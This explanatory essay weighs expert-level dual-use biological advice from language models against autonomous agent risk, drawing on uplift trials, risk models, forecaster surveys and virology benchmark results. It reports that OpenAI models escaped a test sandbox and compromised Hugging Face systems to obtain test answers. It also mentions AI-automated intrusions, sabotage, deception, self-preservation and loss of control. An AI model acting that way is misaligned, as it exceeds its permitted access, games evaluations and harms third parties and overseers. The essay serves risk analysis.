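# Expert-level dual-use advice from language models and autonomous agent risk: which is the greater near-term concern

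## What is being compared: advice, uplift and autonomous agents

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and plan work. Since late 2023, the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have published policies on the catastrophes their models might contribute to. Much of that discussion concerns two dangers. One is that a model might give a would-be attacker specialist guidance, above all in biology. The other is that a model working as an agent, using tools with little supervision, might do damage that nobody asked for. Some researchers and developers think expert advice is the nearer danger and should get research attention first.

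### Advice and information

Dual-use knowledge has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, gives the example of biological research skill in its survey of company practice, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). This skill speeds up drug discovery but could also make it easier to develop a weapon.

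Libraries and the internet already hold much of this knowledge, so the worry about language models is mostly about advice. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) describes the hypothesis that a model could become a "virtual substitute for an expert adviser" on producing chemical or biological weapons. (Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president.) Expert-level advice here means guidance as good as a trained specialist would give, fitted to the asker's own problem. Unlike a manual, which describes how the work should go, an adviser can look at a photograph of how it actually went, suggest the most likely fault and answer the next question.

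Karnofsky thinks a human specialist might be able to guide a novice, someone with little or no practical training in the field, from a distance in this way. When he wrote, efforts to test the idea were still under way. He describes one test without AI, in which only some participants can message a human expert while they work. If those participants did no better than the rest, there would be little reason to fear a model that only matched the expert.

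Language models already have some of the adviser's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes models that pull scattered information together, tailor it to a particular activity and troubleshoot by video and audio in real time. It also says that models have some kinds of tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people mostly learn by practice or from colleagues. Tacit knowledge matters most to the dispute because it is what search engines are worst at supplying.

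### Capability, uplift and risk

A model's capability is what it can do. Researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which they score the model without a human user. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the best other resources, usually the internet. Measuring uplift requires an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who do not. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and much of it depends on facts outside the model, such as how many people want to cause the harm and what materials they can get.

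Karnofsky's ideal uplift trial would take determined, reasonably talented people with no relevant expertise, give them all basic equipment and public sources, and give half of them the model as well. It would then record how often each group succeeded in making and releasing a weapon. Nobody can run this trial, but it is a useful standard because it measures two separate things: whether people with the model succeed reasonably often, and whether they succeed more often than the control group. A model could raise the success rate above the control group's and still leave success very unlikely.

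A little arithmetic shows how far uplift is from risk. Suppose that A people a year attempt some attack, that each succeeds with probability p, and that a success does harm H. The expected harm is A × p × H. If a model raises the probability from p₀ to p₁ and changes nothing else, the harm it adds each year is

A × (p₁ − p₀) × H.

An uplift trial can estimate only the term in brackets. If, to use invented figures, there were five attempts a year and a model raised the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, it would quadruple the success rate and add about one expected success every 67 years. Whether that increase is tolerable depends on H, which no trial measures. Trials also can't show whether easy access to advice would increase A by tempting people who would otherwise never have tried.

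Ratios mislead for the same reason. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of a 5% rise in deaths, which is far worse if the cause is heart attacks than if it is sharks.

Companies nonetheless tend to base decisions on capability, which is the easiest of these quantities to measure. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), their usual tool is the capability threshold, a level of performance that triggers extra safeguards against dangerous help, such as refusal training, filters and access rules. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Older industries state their limits as probabilities of harm. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. No AI developer can calculate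 a figure like that for a biological attack, so thresholds are a reasonable stopgap, but they don't account for attackers or defences.

The comparison needs a threat model, an explicit account of who could cause a harm, by what general route, and what stands in the way. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, describes an actor trying to reach a gate on a partly built ladder. Money, training, premises and materials are rungs the actor may already have. A model can add some rungs but not others. The same model may therefore give little help to a novice who lacks a laboratory but a good deal to a trained group that has one.

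### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the total risk, and marginal risk is the part that would not exist without the model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) analysed misuse in terms of marginal risk. This makes sense because a model that only repeats what attackers can already find does not make anyone less safe.

It is unclear what "without it" means. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several baselines in use, including the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's current one. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. If the baseline moves with each release, developers can accept a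 series of small increases in risk that add up to a large one. For example, if each of ten successive models raised the risk 10% above the previous model's, every increase would look modest, but the absolute risk would end at about 2.6 times its starting level. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least declare whether their baseline includes existing AI systems.

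Comparing advice with autonomous agents also raises a problem of baselines. People attempted biological attacks before language models existed, so an analyst can estimate the earlier risk and then how much a model adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies in this way, but notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. Compared with a world without AI, all of the risk from those scenarios is added risk. It would be unfair to compare the risk that advice adds over last year's models with the entire risk from agents, or to dismiss agents because there are no historical frequencies for them. A fair comparison needs the same baseline for both and an estimate of the expected harm from each, even if it is rough.

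### Who supplies the intent, and who does the work

An AI agent is a system that uses tools and takes actions, such as editing files or operating websites, to reach a goal with little or no human oversight. Autonomous agent risk is the risk of harm from an AI system that takes actions its developers and users did not intend. The most extreme form is loss of control, in which people cannot regain command of a system or can do so only with extreme effort or losses. According to Bengio and colleagues, the conditions for loss of control are sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity.

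Misuse is harm that a person intends and a model helps cause. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, groups risks largely by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because different actors call for different defences. Intent alone doesn't distinguish advice from agents, since a malicious person can use either, so the comparison must also consider whether the person or the model carries out the task.

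| | A person does the work, on the model's advice | An AI system does the work |
|---|---|---|
| **A person intends the harm** | Misuse of advice: a specialist's guidance for someone who wants a weapon | Misuse of an agent: an attack carried out on a person's orders |
| **No person intends the harm** | Bad advice: a patient follows a wrong diagnosis in good faith | Autonomous agent risk: actions that neither developer nor user intended |

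The table sorts cases only by whether a person wanted the harm, which leaves open whether an AI system can have intentions of its own.

Some real cases are hard to classify, such as when a person orders an agent to attack a network. In November 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. This is misuse, and the defences against misuse apply: refusing the request, spotting the account and restricting access. But advice had little to do with it, since an attacker in this position can hand over steps that he would otherwise have to learn. The table's columns are also matters of degree, since the remaining 10–20% of the effort was human.

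An agent can cause damage while pursuing an innocent task. Shah and colleagues imagine one that runs a power grid, does not register that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes an outage. No person wanted the outage, so it belongs at the bottom right. An incident from July 2026 is harder to place. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, to obtain answers to the test. OpenAI had set the models a hacking exercise, but nobody had ordered an attack on Hugging Face. The incident is still an example of autonomous agent risk, because the definition depends on the models' actions and not on whether their original task was harmless.

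The last case is an agent that runs scientific software for a malicious user. General-purpose agents can now operate specialised biological design tools in response to ordinary conversation, which opens those tools to people with less skill. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much difference this makes. The user supplies the intent, the agent does the computing, and people still have to do the physical work. The case therefore spans the top row, and an uplift trial would count the agent's contribution along with any advice it gave. Better agents can thus increase the danger on which the argument for putting advice first is based.

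"Advice versus agents" therefore compares only the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table. Leaving out bad advice matters little here, because its harms fall mostly on individuals. Leaving out the misuse of agents is a much bigger problem, because the same event can then support both rankings. If a person orders an agent to carry out a cyberattack, someone who thinks misuse is the greater danger can count it as misuse, and someone more worried about agents can count it as an agent incident.

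A remedy for one row does not necessarily help with the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI systems follow human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants to cause harm. They think approaches without this side effect are possible in principle.

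### Why biology dominates

The argument about advice could apply to any field in which lack of skill holds attackers back, but most of the literature is about biology. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) prioritises biological threats over chemical ones because of their cost-effectiveness, concealability, potential virulence and capacity to disrupt society. Pathogens replicate and spread, often undetected, which is why the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Catastrophic AI misuse*, ranks them as its chief concern among destructive technologies. Expertise may also be the main thing attackers lack. Karnofsky holds that an experienced person could produce certain chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget and without materials that are especially hard to obtain, though other specialists dispute this. By contrast, a model can explain a good deal about nuclear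 weapons but cannot supply enriched uranium.

Chemistry shares much of this structure, and company policies usually group it with biology. But a chemical agent does not reproduce, so the harm depends far more on how much an attacker can make and deliver. Evaluators have also studied chemical uplift less than biological uplift, as Bengio and colleagues note. The shortage of results reflects this lack of testing and is not evidence that the uplift is small.

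Cyberattacks take place on computers, where an agent can do most of the work, and developers can train models on coding tasks whose results are easy to check. As a result, most of the real incidents in this debate involve cyber. The worst case is milder than in biology. 80,000 Hours judges that even the most damaging cyberattack would come nowhere near causing human extinction by itself, though it might give someone access to a weapon that could. The evidence on biological risk is much less direct, because treaties and national security law limit what researchers may test or publish, and researchers often have to use harmless stand-in tasks.

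## The argument for putting dual-use advice first

There is no standard statement of the argument that advice should come before agents. Companies, their executives and think-tank authors have each defended parts of it, usually while arguing for something else. Put together, the parts make six premises and a conclusion:

1. A successful biological attack could be catastrophic, and it is hard to defend against one.
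2. Scarce expertise is a main barrier to such an attack.
3. Current language models supply that expertise.
4. Novices can use what the models tell them.
5. The advice reaches people who would misuse it.
6. Autonomous agents cannot yet do comparable harm.
7. Research should therefore go to dual-use knowledge first.

The first five premises amount to a claim that advice adds a large risk now, and the sixth is that agents add a smaller one. Even if all six are true, the conclusion also depends on the assumption that research should go wherever the near-term risk is largest.

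### Who holds which part

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) comes closest to making the whole argument. That July, Anthropic's chief executive told a US Senate subcommittee that bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, and that within two or three years people might misuse AI systems to cause large-scale destruction, particularly through biology. He placed the dangers of autonomous systems further off and thought it might be best to approach them indirectly, using nearer problems as practice. He wanted misuse to have "top priority in testing" because it was both imminent and severe, but he was setting a priority for tests of new models, not for research in general. He also described most AI systems of the time as passive, merely conversing with users.

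Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, gives less support for putting dual-use advice first than a famous line from it suggests. "Biology is by far the area I'm most worried about," he wrote, in a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted under the heading of terrorism. That line compares biology only with other forms of misuse, so it doesn't show how he ranks misuse against autonomy. The news site Quartz's summary of the essay lists five dangers, with autonomy first and misuse by individuals second.

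The fullest defence of the premise about severity is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). Anthropic thinks that even a modest rise in the chance of a biological attack should be a high priority, because pathogens have caused some of the worst catastrophes in history, an attack may come without warning, and robust defences are harder to build against pathogens than against hackers. The company puts threats with pandemic potential ahead of chemical ones. Chemical attackers would probably have to mount many smaller attacks to do catastrophic damage, which would give the authorities chances to catch them.

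Amodei told the senators that some steps towards a biological weapon required knowledge that nobody could find on Google or in textbooks. Karnofsky adds that few people have the expertise to develop a given weapon, and that even fewer would also want to. If a model could stand in for the expert, people who wanted to develop a weapon would no longer need that expertise themselves. But expertise is not the only barrier. Karnofsky says the danger also depends on how well society controls key materials and technologies.

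The claim that models supply the expertise also goes back to 2023. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how Anthropic and leading biosecurity specialists spent more than 150 hours over six months probing a model without its usual monitoring. The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, though in most areas this was infrequent. Anthropic judged that the help to an attacker was "likely small today" but expected it to become a real danger within two or three years if nobody acted. That period ended in July 2026, but the forecast is hard to score because it assumed no safeguards and Anthropic had already begun to add them. In its 2026 report, the company says only that its most capable models may be able to significantly help people with basic technical training, and that this is highly uncertain.

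Anthropic expects the process to take months, so someone without training would probably need dozens of answers spread over weeks or longer. The premise that novices can use the advice therefore depends on whether a model can coach them over a long period. One excellent answer or a high score on a list of questions would not establish this.

The argument requires that dangerous advice is getting through to dangerous people now, which is a stronger claim than its supposed defenders, Amodei and Anthropic, have made. Both warned of what might happen without safeguards, while installing safeguards on their own models. Amodei's remaining worry was that attackers might build their own model, steal one or adapt an openly released one.

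Of the argument's premises, the one about agents has the weakest support in these sources. In 2023 Anthropic placed deception by AI systems on a longer time scale than biological misuse. By February 2026 it was using its models heavily as agents in its own work and counted sabotage by an AI system among its four priority threats. It judged the potential impact of sabotage to be in the range of the largest risks that concern it.

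Most of the support for the argument thus comes from one company and from Karnofsky, who is married to its president. It is hard to say whether this interest would lead them to overstate or understate the risk. Warnings about dangerous models can make a cautious developer look good, and Quartz interpreted Amodei's essay partly as that kind of positioning. But such warnings also invite regulation of the developer's own product. It would be more useful to check whether people without a stake in the company reach similar estimates.

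### Karnofsky's tripwires and the opposite ranking

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, approached priorities through the idea of a tripwire, a capability dangerous enough that a developer should have strong protections ready before a model acquires it. He looked for capabilities that met five conditions:

- They had a plausible threat model.
- Keeping the risk low could require protections that are difficult to put in place.
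- Without those protections, the damage could be very high.
- The description was precise enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might arrive fairly soon.

He used "very high damage" to mean a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.

This produced six candidates. The first two are the ability to advise a non-expert on producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, and the ability to help a moderately resourced state develop far more damaging weapons of the same kind. Two more concern cyberattacks, one by raising such a state's operations to the level of the best intelligence services and the other by greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of software flaws. The last two are the ability to make professional persuasion much more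 cost-effective and the ability to automate AI research.

Karnofsky's comments on damage come close to a partial ranking of the six tripwires, although he does not rank them. He thinks a biological attack could plausibly cost trillions of dollars, and that the case for very high damage is probably weaker for cyberattacks than for some of the other risks. Automated AI research is the tripwire most relevant to autonomous agents, because rapid, automated changes in how developers build AI could produce systems with dangerous goals of their own. He calls this danger speculative and highly debatable, but notes that some people think the stakes include extinction. Readers who discount speculative harms can use these comments to support putting dual-use advice first, but those who give extreme outcomes more weight could conclude the opposite.

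Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the main danger comes from agency. They say that unchecked AI agents create risks ranging from misuse by malicious people to an irreversible loss of human control, and that current training methods can produce deception and self-preservation. They instead propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals in it. Their proposal almost reverses the case for putting advice first, because it would keep the expert answers and remove the capacity to act. Such a system would still need some protection against users who asked it how to do harm.

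### How small changes in probability become large numbers

The previous section gave a formula for the harm that a model adds each year:

A × (p₁ − p₀) × H

With H measured in deaths, two invented cases show how much depends on the starting point. Suppose there is one attempt a year, a success kills a million people, and a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%. The model then adds

1 × (0.02 − 0.01) × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths a year.

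If it instead raises the chance from 0.01% to 0.02%, the result is

1 × (0.0002 − 0.0001) × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year.

The model doubles the attacker's chances in both cases, but the harm differs by a factor of a hundred.

An uplift trial of ordinary size could not easily distinguish these cases. In a control group of 100 people, the probability of seeing no successes is about 37% if the true rate is 1% and about 99% if it is 0.01%. Seeing no successes would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower rate. The argument relies on a very large H to make tiny probabilities matter, but experiments are worst at measuring probabilities that small.

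The formula also holds the number of attempts fixed. If a model doubled both the attempts and the chance of success in the first case, expected deaths would go from 10,000 a year to 40,000, so the model would add 30,000 rather than 10,000.

### From test results to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, puts numbers into a more detailed version of this formula. It covers a single threat model, in which one person or a very small group makes a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti concentrates on people without expert training because experts and better-resourced groups can plausibly do this already, so a language model would make less difference to them.

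His model multiplies six factors:

- the number of people in each educational group who have enough money for the equipment
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who would also manage the practical side, such as avoiding detection
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
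- the number of deaths if it did

Test results inform the six factors mainly through laboratory skill. Righetti imagines a randomised trial in which a future model raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work by 10 percentage points, and a second in which it also helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. He then asks how these results would change the six factors. The first trial gives the new success rate for graduates, but he has to judge for himself how much the model would help other groups and whether more people would try once they knew their chances had improved.

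| Righetti's central values, without AI and with it | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

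With these changes, the number of people able to make a known virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic from an attack with such a virus rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the additional deaths at roughly $100 billion a year. In a further scenario, where AI or other tools also help to identify more dangerous viruses, expected deaths are about 52,000 a year.

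The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to want to try. On his central values, trained biologists account for roughly 70% of the chance of an attack before the change, and science graduates account for about 60% afterwards. Much of the increase also comes from assuming that people in the two less-trained groups become more likely to try. Without that assumption, the probability of an epidemic would rise only a little more than half as far. When Righetti varies only the graduates' laboratory success rate, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year even at 10% success. At that same rate, with one graduate in a million willing to try, they exceed 100,000.

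Righetti's estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1,200 to 305,000 annual deaths in the main AI scenario. He considers the evidence good on how many people have the relevant education and how deadly epidemics are, but poor on how many people would want to cause one and whether their virus would spread.

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model and entered their own values. The group's median rose from 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI to 8,000 with it, which is close to Righetti's result. But they had read his reasoning first, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. The median for the six specialists alone rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, a far smaller effect than Righetti estimated.

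Righetti's conclusion is more moderate than the argument for putting advice first. He thinks models with these abilities would justify targeted safeguards, but he warns against overreaction. Tens of thousands of expected deaths a year would be grave, but governments would still have to weigh them against natural pandemics and other global health problems.

### What forecasters expect

Righetti also drew on a larger survey that he helped run. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system had matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.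 At 100,000 or more deaths per epidemic, that increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year.

Most participants did not expect a model to do so well on the test until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The specialists gave the 1.5% risk figure in answer to a hypothetical question, so it is not necessarily their estimate now. Someone who sees a model pass a test five years early may decide that the test was less informative than it seemed.

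In a second survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome of a 2025 laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to models would complete three core tasks. About 5% did, no better than the control group. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists did worst, though the groups were too small for firm conclusions about who forecasts best.

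Three months later, 65 of the 77 gave new estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. After learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with a model and 5% without. Their median for that case was 0.7%, about twice the original estimate. That increase is smaller than the fivefold gain in laboratory success, which makes sense if skill is one obstacle among several.

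Across the two surveys, forecasters underestimated how well models would do on a test and overestimated how much models would help people do lab work. The claims that models have the knowledge and that novices can use it therefore need separate evidence.

Respondents also disagreed widely around the medians. In the initial survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of them put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher. The main estimates are also not independent. Righetti co-wrote the initial survey and used it in his model, and Anthropic cites his model when it says that AI could materially raise the likelihood of attacks. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be.

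The forecasts about safeguards partly conflict with the premise that biological attacks are hard to defend against. Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked specialists to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus, and their median forecast of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers protected their models against misuse and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar products to screen customers and orders. On those figures, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. Defence may still be very hard once a pathogen is spreading, which is Anthropic's main concern, but there is more opportunity for it before then.

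### Does the larger risk deserve the research?

Even if advice is the larger risk today, research priorities should depend on how much extra work would reduce each risk, and that can favour the smaller one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that advice causes 10,000 expected deaths a year and agents cause 2,000. If another $10 million of research on each would cut the risk from advice by 0.1% and the risk from agents by 2%, it would prevent 10 deaths a year from advice and 40 from agents.

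A gap like that could arise because one field is neglected and its easy discoveries have not yet been made. There is little evidence on this point. Anthropic guesses that the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are looking for serious misalignment (goals or behaviour that developers did not intend) in its deployed models at any given time. A fair comparison would require a similar estimate for biological misuse, including government work that never becomes public.

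The gap could also come from tractability, meaning how easy it is to make progress on a problem. If the forecasters are right about safeguards and screening, biological misuse is quite tractable. That is a good reason to fund work on it, but some of the money should go to passing laws and running screening systems rather than to research. Technical problems also remain. Karnofsky points out that nobody yet knows how to make models reliably refuse harmful requests without also making them refuse nearly everything, and that protecting a model from theft by determined attackers could take a lot of advance planning.

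He is less hopeful about agents. When he wrote, the science of detecting and controlling AI systems that seek power was young, and it was unclear when reliable methods would exist. If a solution will take ten years to find and the danger is eight years away, work that starts now will finish two years late, even though the danger today is small. Ranking by near-term risk would postpone that work until it could no longer help.

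Anthropic's criteria for choosing threats also include factors other than expected damage, such as how hard it is to get early warning. Rare catastrophes give defenders little chance to learn from experience, which favours prevention in biology. Agents have been causing smaller incidents that developers can learn from, such as the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, but that advantage would shrink if more capable systems became better at hiding what they do. Reversibility also doesn't clearly favour either priority. An epidemic eventually ends, although its deaths are permanent, whereas a real loss of control might leave nobody able to correct it. But an openly released model can't be recalled, so a mistake about dangerous advice can be permanent as well.

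Another reason to start with advice is Amodei's claim that nearer risks provide practice for later ones. Methods for testing models, monitoring their use and protecting them from theft should carry over to agents to some extent. But Anthropic now says that working on sabotage will also give it early experience of problems it expects to face later. If practice on either threat helps with others, this benefit is not by itself a reason to put advice first.

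The two topics also draw on partly separate research resources. A virologist who runs trials with novices cannot easily switch to studying deception in AI systems, and many funders can support both. Putting one topic first makes most sense where they compete for a limited resource, such as the weeks available for testing a model before its release. A developer at that point has to decide whether this model is safe to release, so imminence and severity are close to the right criteria. That was Amodei's original claim, and it is easier to defend than a general priority for research on dual-use knowledge.

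## Whether models know what experts know

The argument's third premise is that current language models supply the expertise an attacker would otherwise lack. Researchers can check part of this directly by asking models and specialists the same hard questions. In biology, the best-known comparison is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. Williams, Righetti and colleagues used this troubleshooting test in their survey of forecasters.

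### How the virology test works

The VCT has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, many of them with images. Fifty-seven virologists helped to develop it, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published alongside the test. Many questions came from obscure problems in the virologists' own experiments, and the developers tried to avoid anything that a web search would answer. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, explains that a question typically gives a laboratory scenario with the necessary information, and the respondent decides which factors matter and which to change.

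Respondents have to pick every correct option and no incorrect ones, so a partly right answer earns nothing. This scoring rule makes the percentages look worse than the knowledge behind them. Suppose a question has five options and someone judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is

0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22.

Random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

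The experts actually averaged 22.1%, according to Ho and Berg (2025) in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The virologists could use the internet, and each answered questions in their own sub-field. None had helped write or review the questions they received. Matching questions to specialties makes the comparison fairer to the experts, since a virologist who has spent ten years on one family of viruses may know little about the techniques used on another.

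It also gives a percentile, which is the share of experts whom the model outscores, by any margin, on each expert's own set of questions. Because the experts averaged only 22%, a model could outscore nearly all of them and still get most of the questions wrong.

The results from early 2025 are now dated, but they changed the debate. AI Frontiers reported that GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts and Gemini 1.5 Pro outscored 67%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in the 75th percentile, OpenAI's o1 in the 89th and its o3 in the 95th, so o3 outscored about 94% of the virologists in their own specialties.

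AI Frontiers concluded that public models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude", since skills once limited to a few hundred top virologists would be available to hundreds of millions of people. The test cannot support this estimate because it shows only that a model can give the answers, not that everyone with access to the model gains the skills.

### Other biology benchmarks

By 2025 several other benchmarks covered related knowledge. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers general biology research skills, and its ProtocolQA section tests troubleshooting with published laboratory procedures that contain deliberately added errors. BioLP-bench is a harder test of similar troubleshooting.

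| Benchmark | Type of question | Expert average | A leading model in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Theory, much of it textbook knowledge | 60% | o1: about 87% |
| ProtocolQA | Errors planted in published procedures | 79% | o3: 78% |
| BioLP-bench | Troubleshooting of common procedures | 38% | o4-mini: 34% |
| VCT | Practical problems in virology | 22% | o3: 95th percentile |

In these figures, most of which AI Frontiers collected, models were far ahead of experts on theory and on the VCT, but roughly level with them or slightly behind on the two tests of general laboratory procedure.

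Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about weapons than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because it draws on tacit knowledge that would matter in practice. Many WMDP questions seem to them more like a science quiz. They also doubt that the errors planted in LAB-Bench's procedures resemble the mistakes people make in a laboratory, and note that a real attacker could look up the correct version of a public procedure.

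To trace the longer trend, they combined figures Lenni Justen published in 2025 with company reports and with expert baselines from a RAND team's benchmarking that year. In early 2023, models mostly scored below the experts on these tests. By mid-2025, they had clearly passed the experts on most of them and were approaching perfect scores. Because the tests agree, the VCT result is unlikely to be a quirk of one set of questions, although most of the tests share a multiple-choice format.

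Free-text answers are closer to what an adviser would give, but they are harder to grade. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had a program grade a model's step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures. They found that the model could give relevant instructions, but that the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study. OpenAI now runs an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, listed among the tests in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

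### The newest scores

Models have improved a great deal since o3. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (July 2026) describes record scores on several of its biology benchmarks. The most recent independent assessment is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on December 2, 2026. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model about three weeks before release and suggested ways to get the best performance from it, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

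GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the VCT, against an expert baseline that SecureBio now gives as 21.6%. In the five-option illustration above, these scores correspond to judging about 91% of the options correctly for the model and 74% for the experts. The model also scored about 61% on a revised version of the test that makes shortcuts in the wording or format harder to exploit, which is good evidence that such shortcuts do not explain the result.

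Both scores were about three percentage points higher than those of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-6.2 Astra also improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised biological knowledge. It remained far above the median expert on all of these tests. SecureBio concluded that the changes were mixed, with no distinct jump in biological capability.

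The percentages exclude questions that the model refused to answer. A model that refused 20 of 100 questions and got 49 of the other 80 right would score 61% rather than 49%. Excluding refusals is sensible for measuring knowledge, but the scores then don't describe what a member of the public can obtain from the released product, which has safeguards.

SecureBio also tested the model as an agent. In one set of tasks, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. A version without biological safeguards achieved between 77.9% and 106.6% of the published performance. In another set, on screening DNA orders, the model scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

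OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has separate biology tests for two risk levels, High and the more serious Critical. Mowshowitz's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says OpenAI rated the model High for biology. Results were slightly worse than before on the High-level tests but slightly better overall on the Critical-level tests.

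Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study published in August, that many benchmark tasks no longer give useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real-world risks, so a flat overall score would be poor evidence that models had stopped improving on those tasks.

### Why high scores no longer settle much

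A benchmark is saturated when models score so well that it can hardly distinguish between them. Ellison and colleagues studied this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of whoever answers it. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a = 1. If a model's ability rises from equal to the difficulty to one unit above it, its chance of success goes from 50% to 73%. If the ability rises from four units above the difficulty to five, the chance goes from 98% to 99%. The improvement in ability is the same, but an evaluator would barely see it on the easier question.

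A score of 61% on the VCT leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the test is not saturated in this sense and can still rank models. But its results now provide much less reassurance than they once did.

That power came from an asymmetry that Ho and Berg describe. A model that does badly on a test of basic virology probably adds little risk, because a useful adviser would need to know the answers. But a useful adviser also needs other things, so a model that does well may or may not be dangerous.

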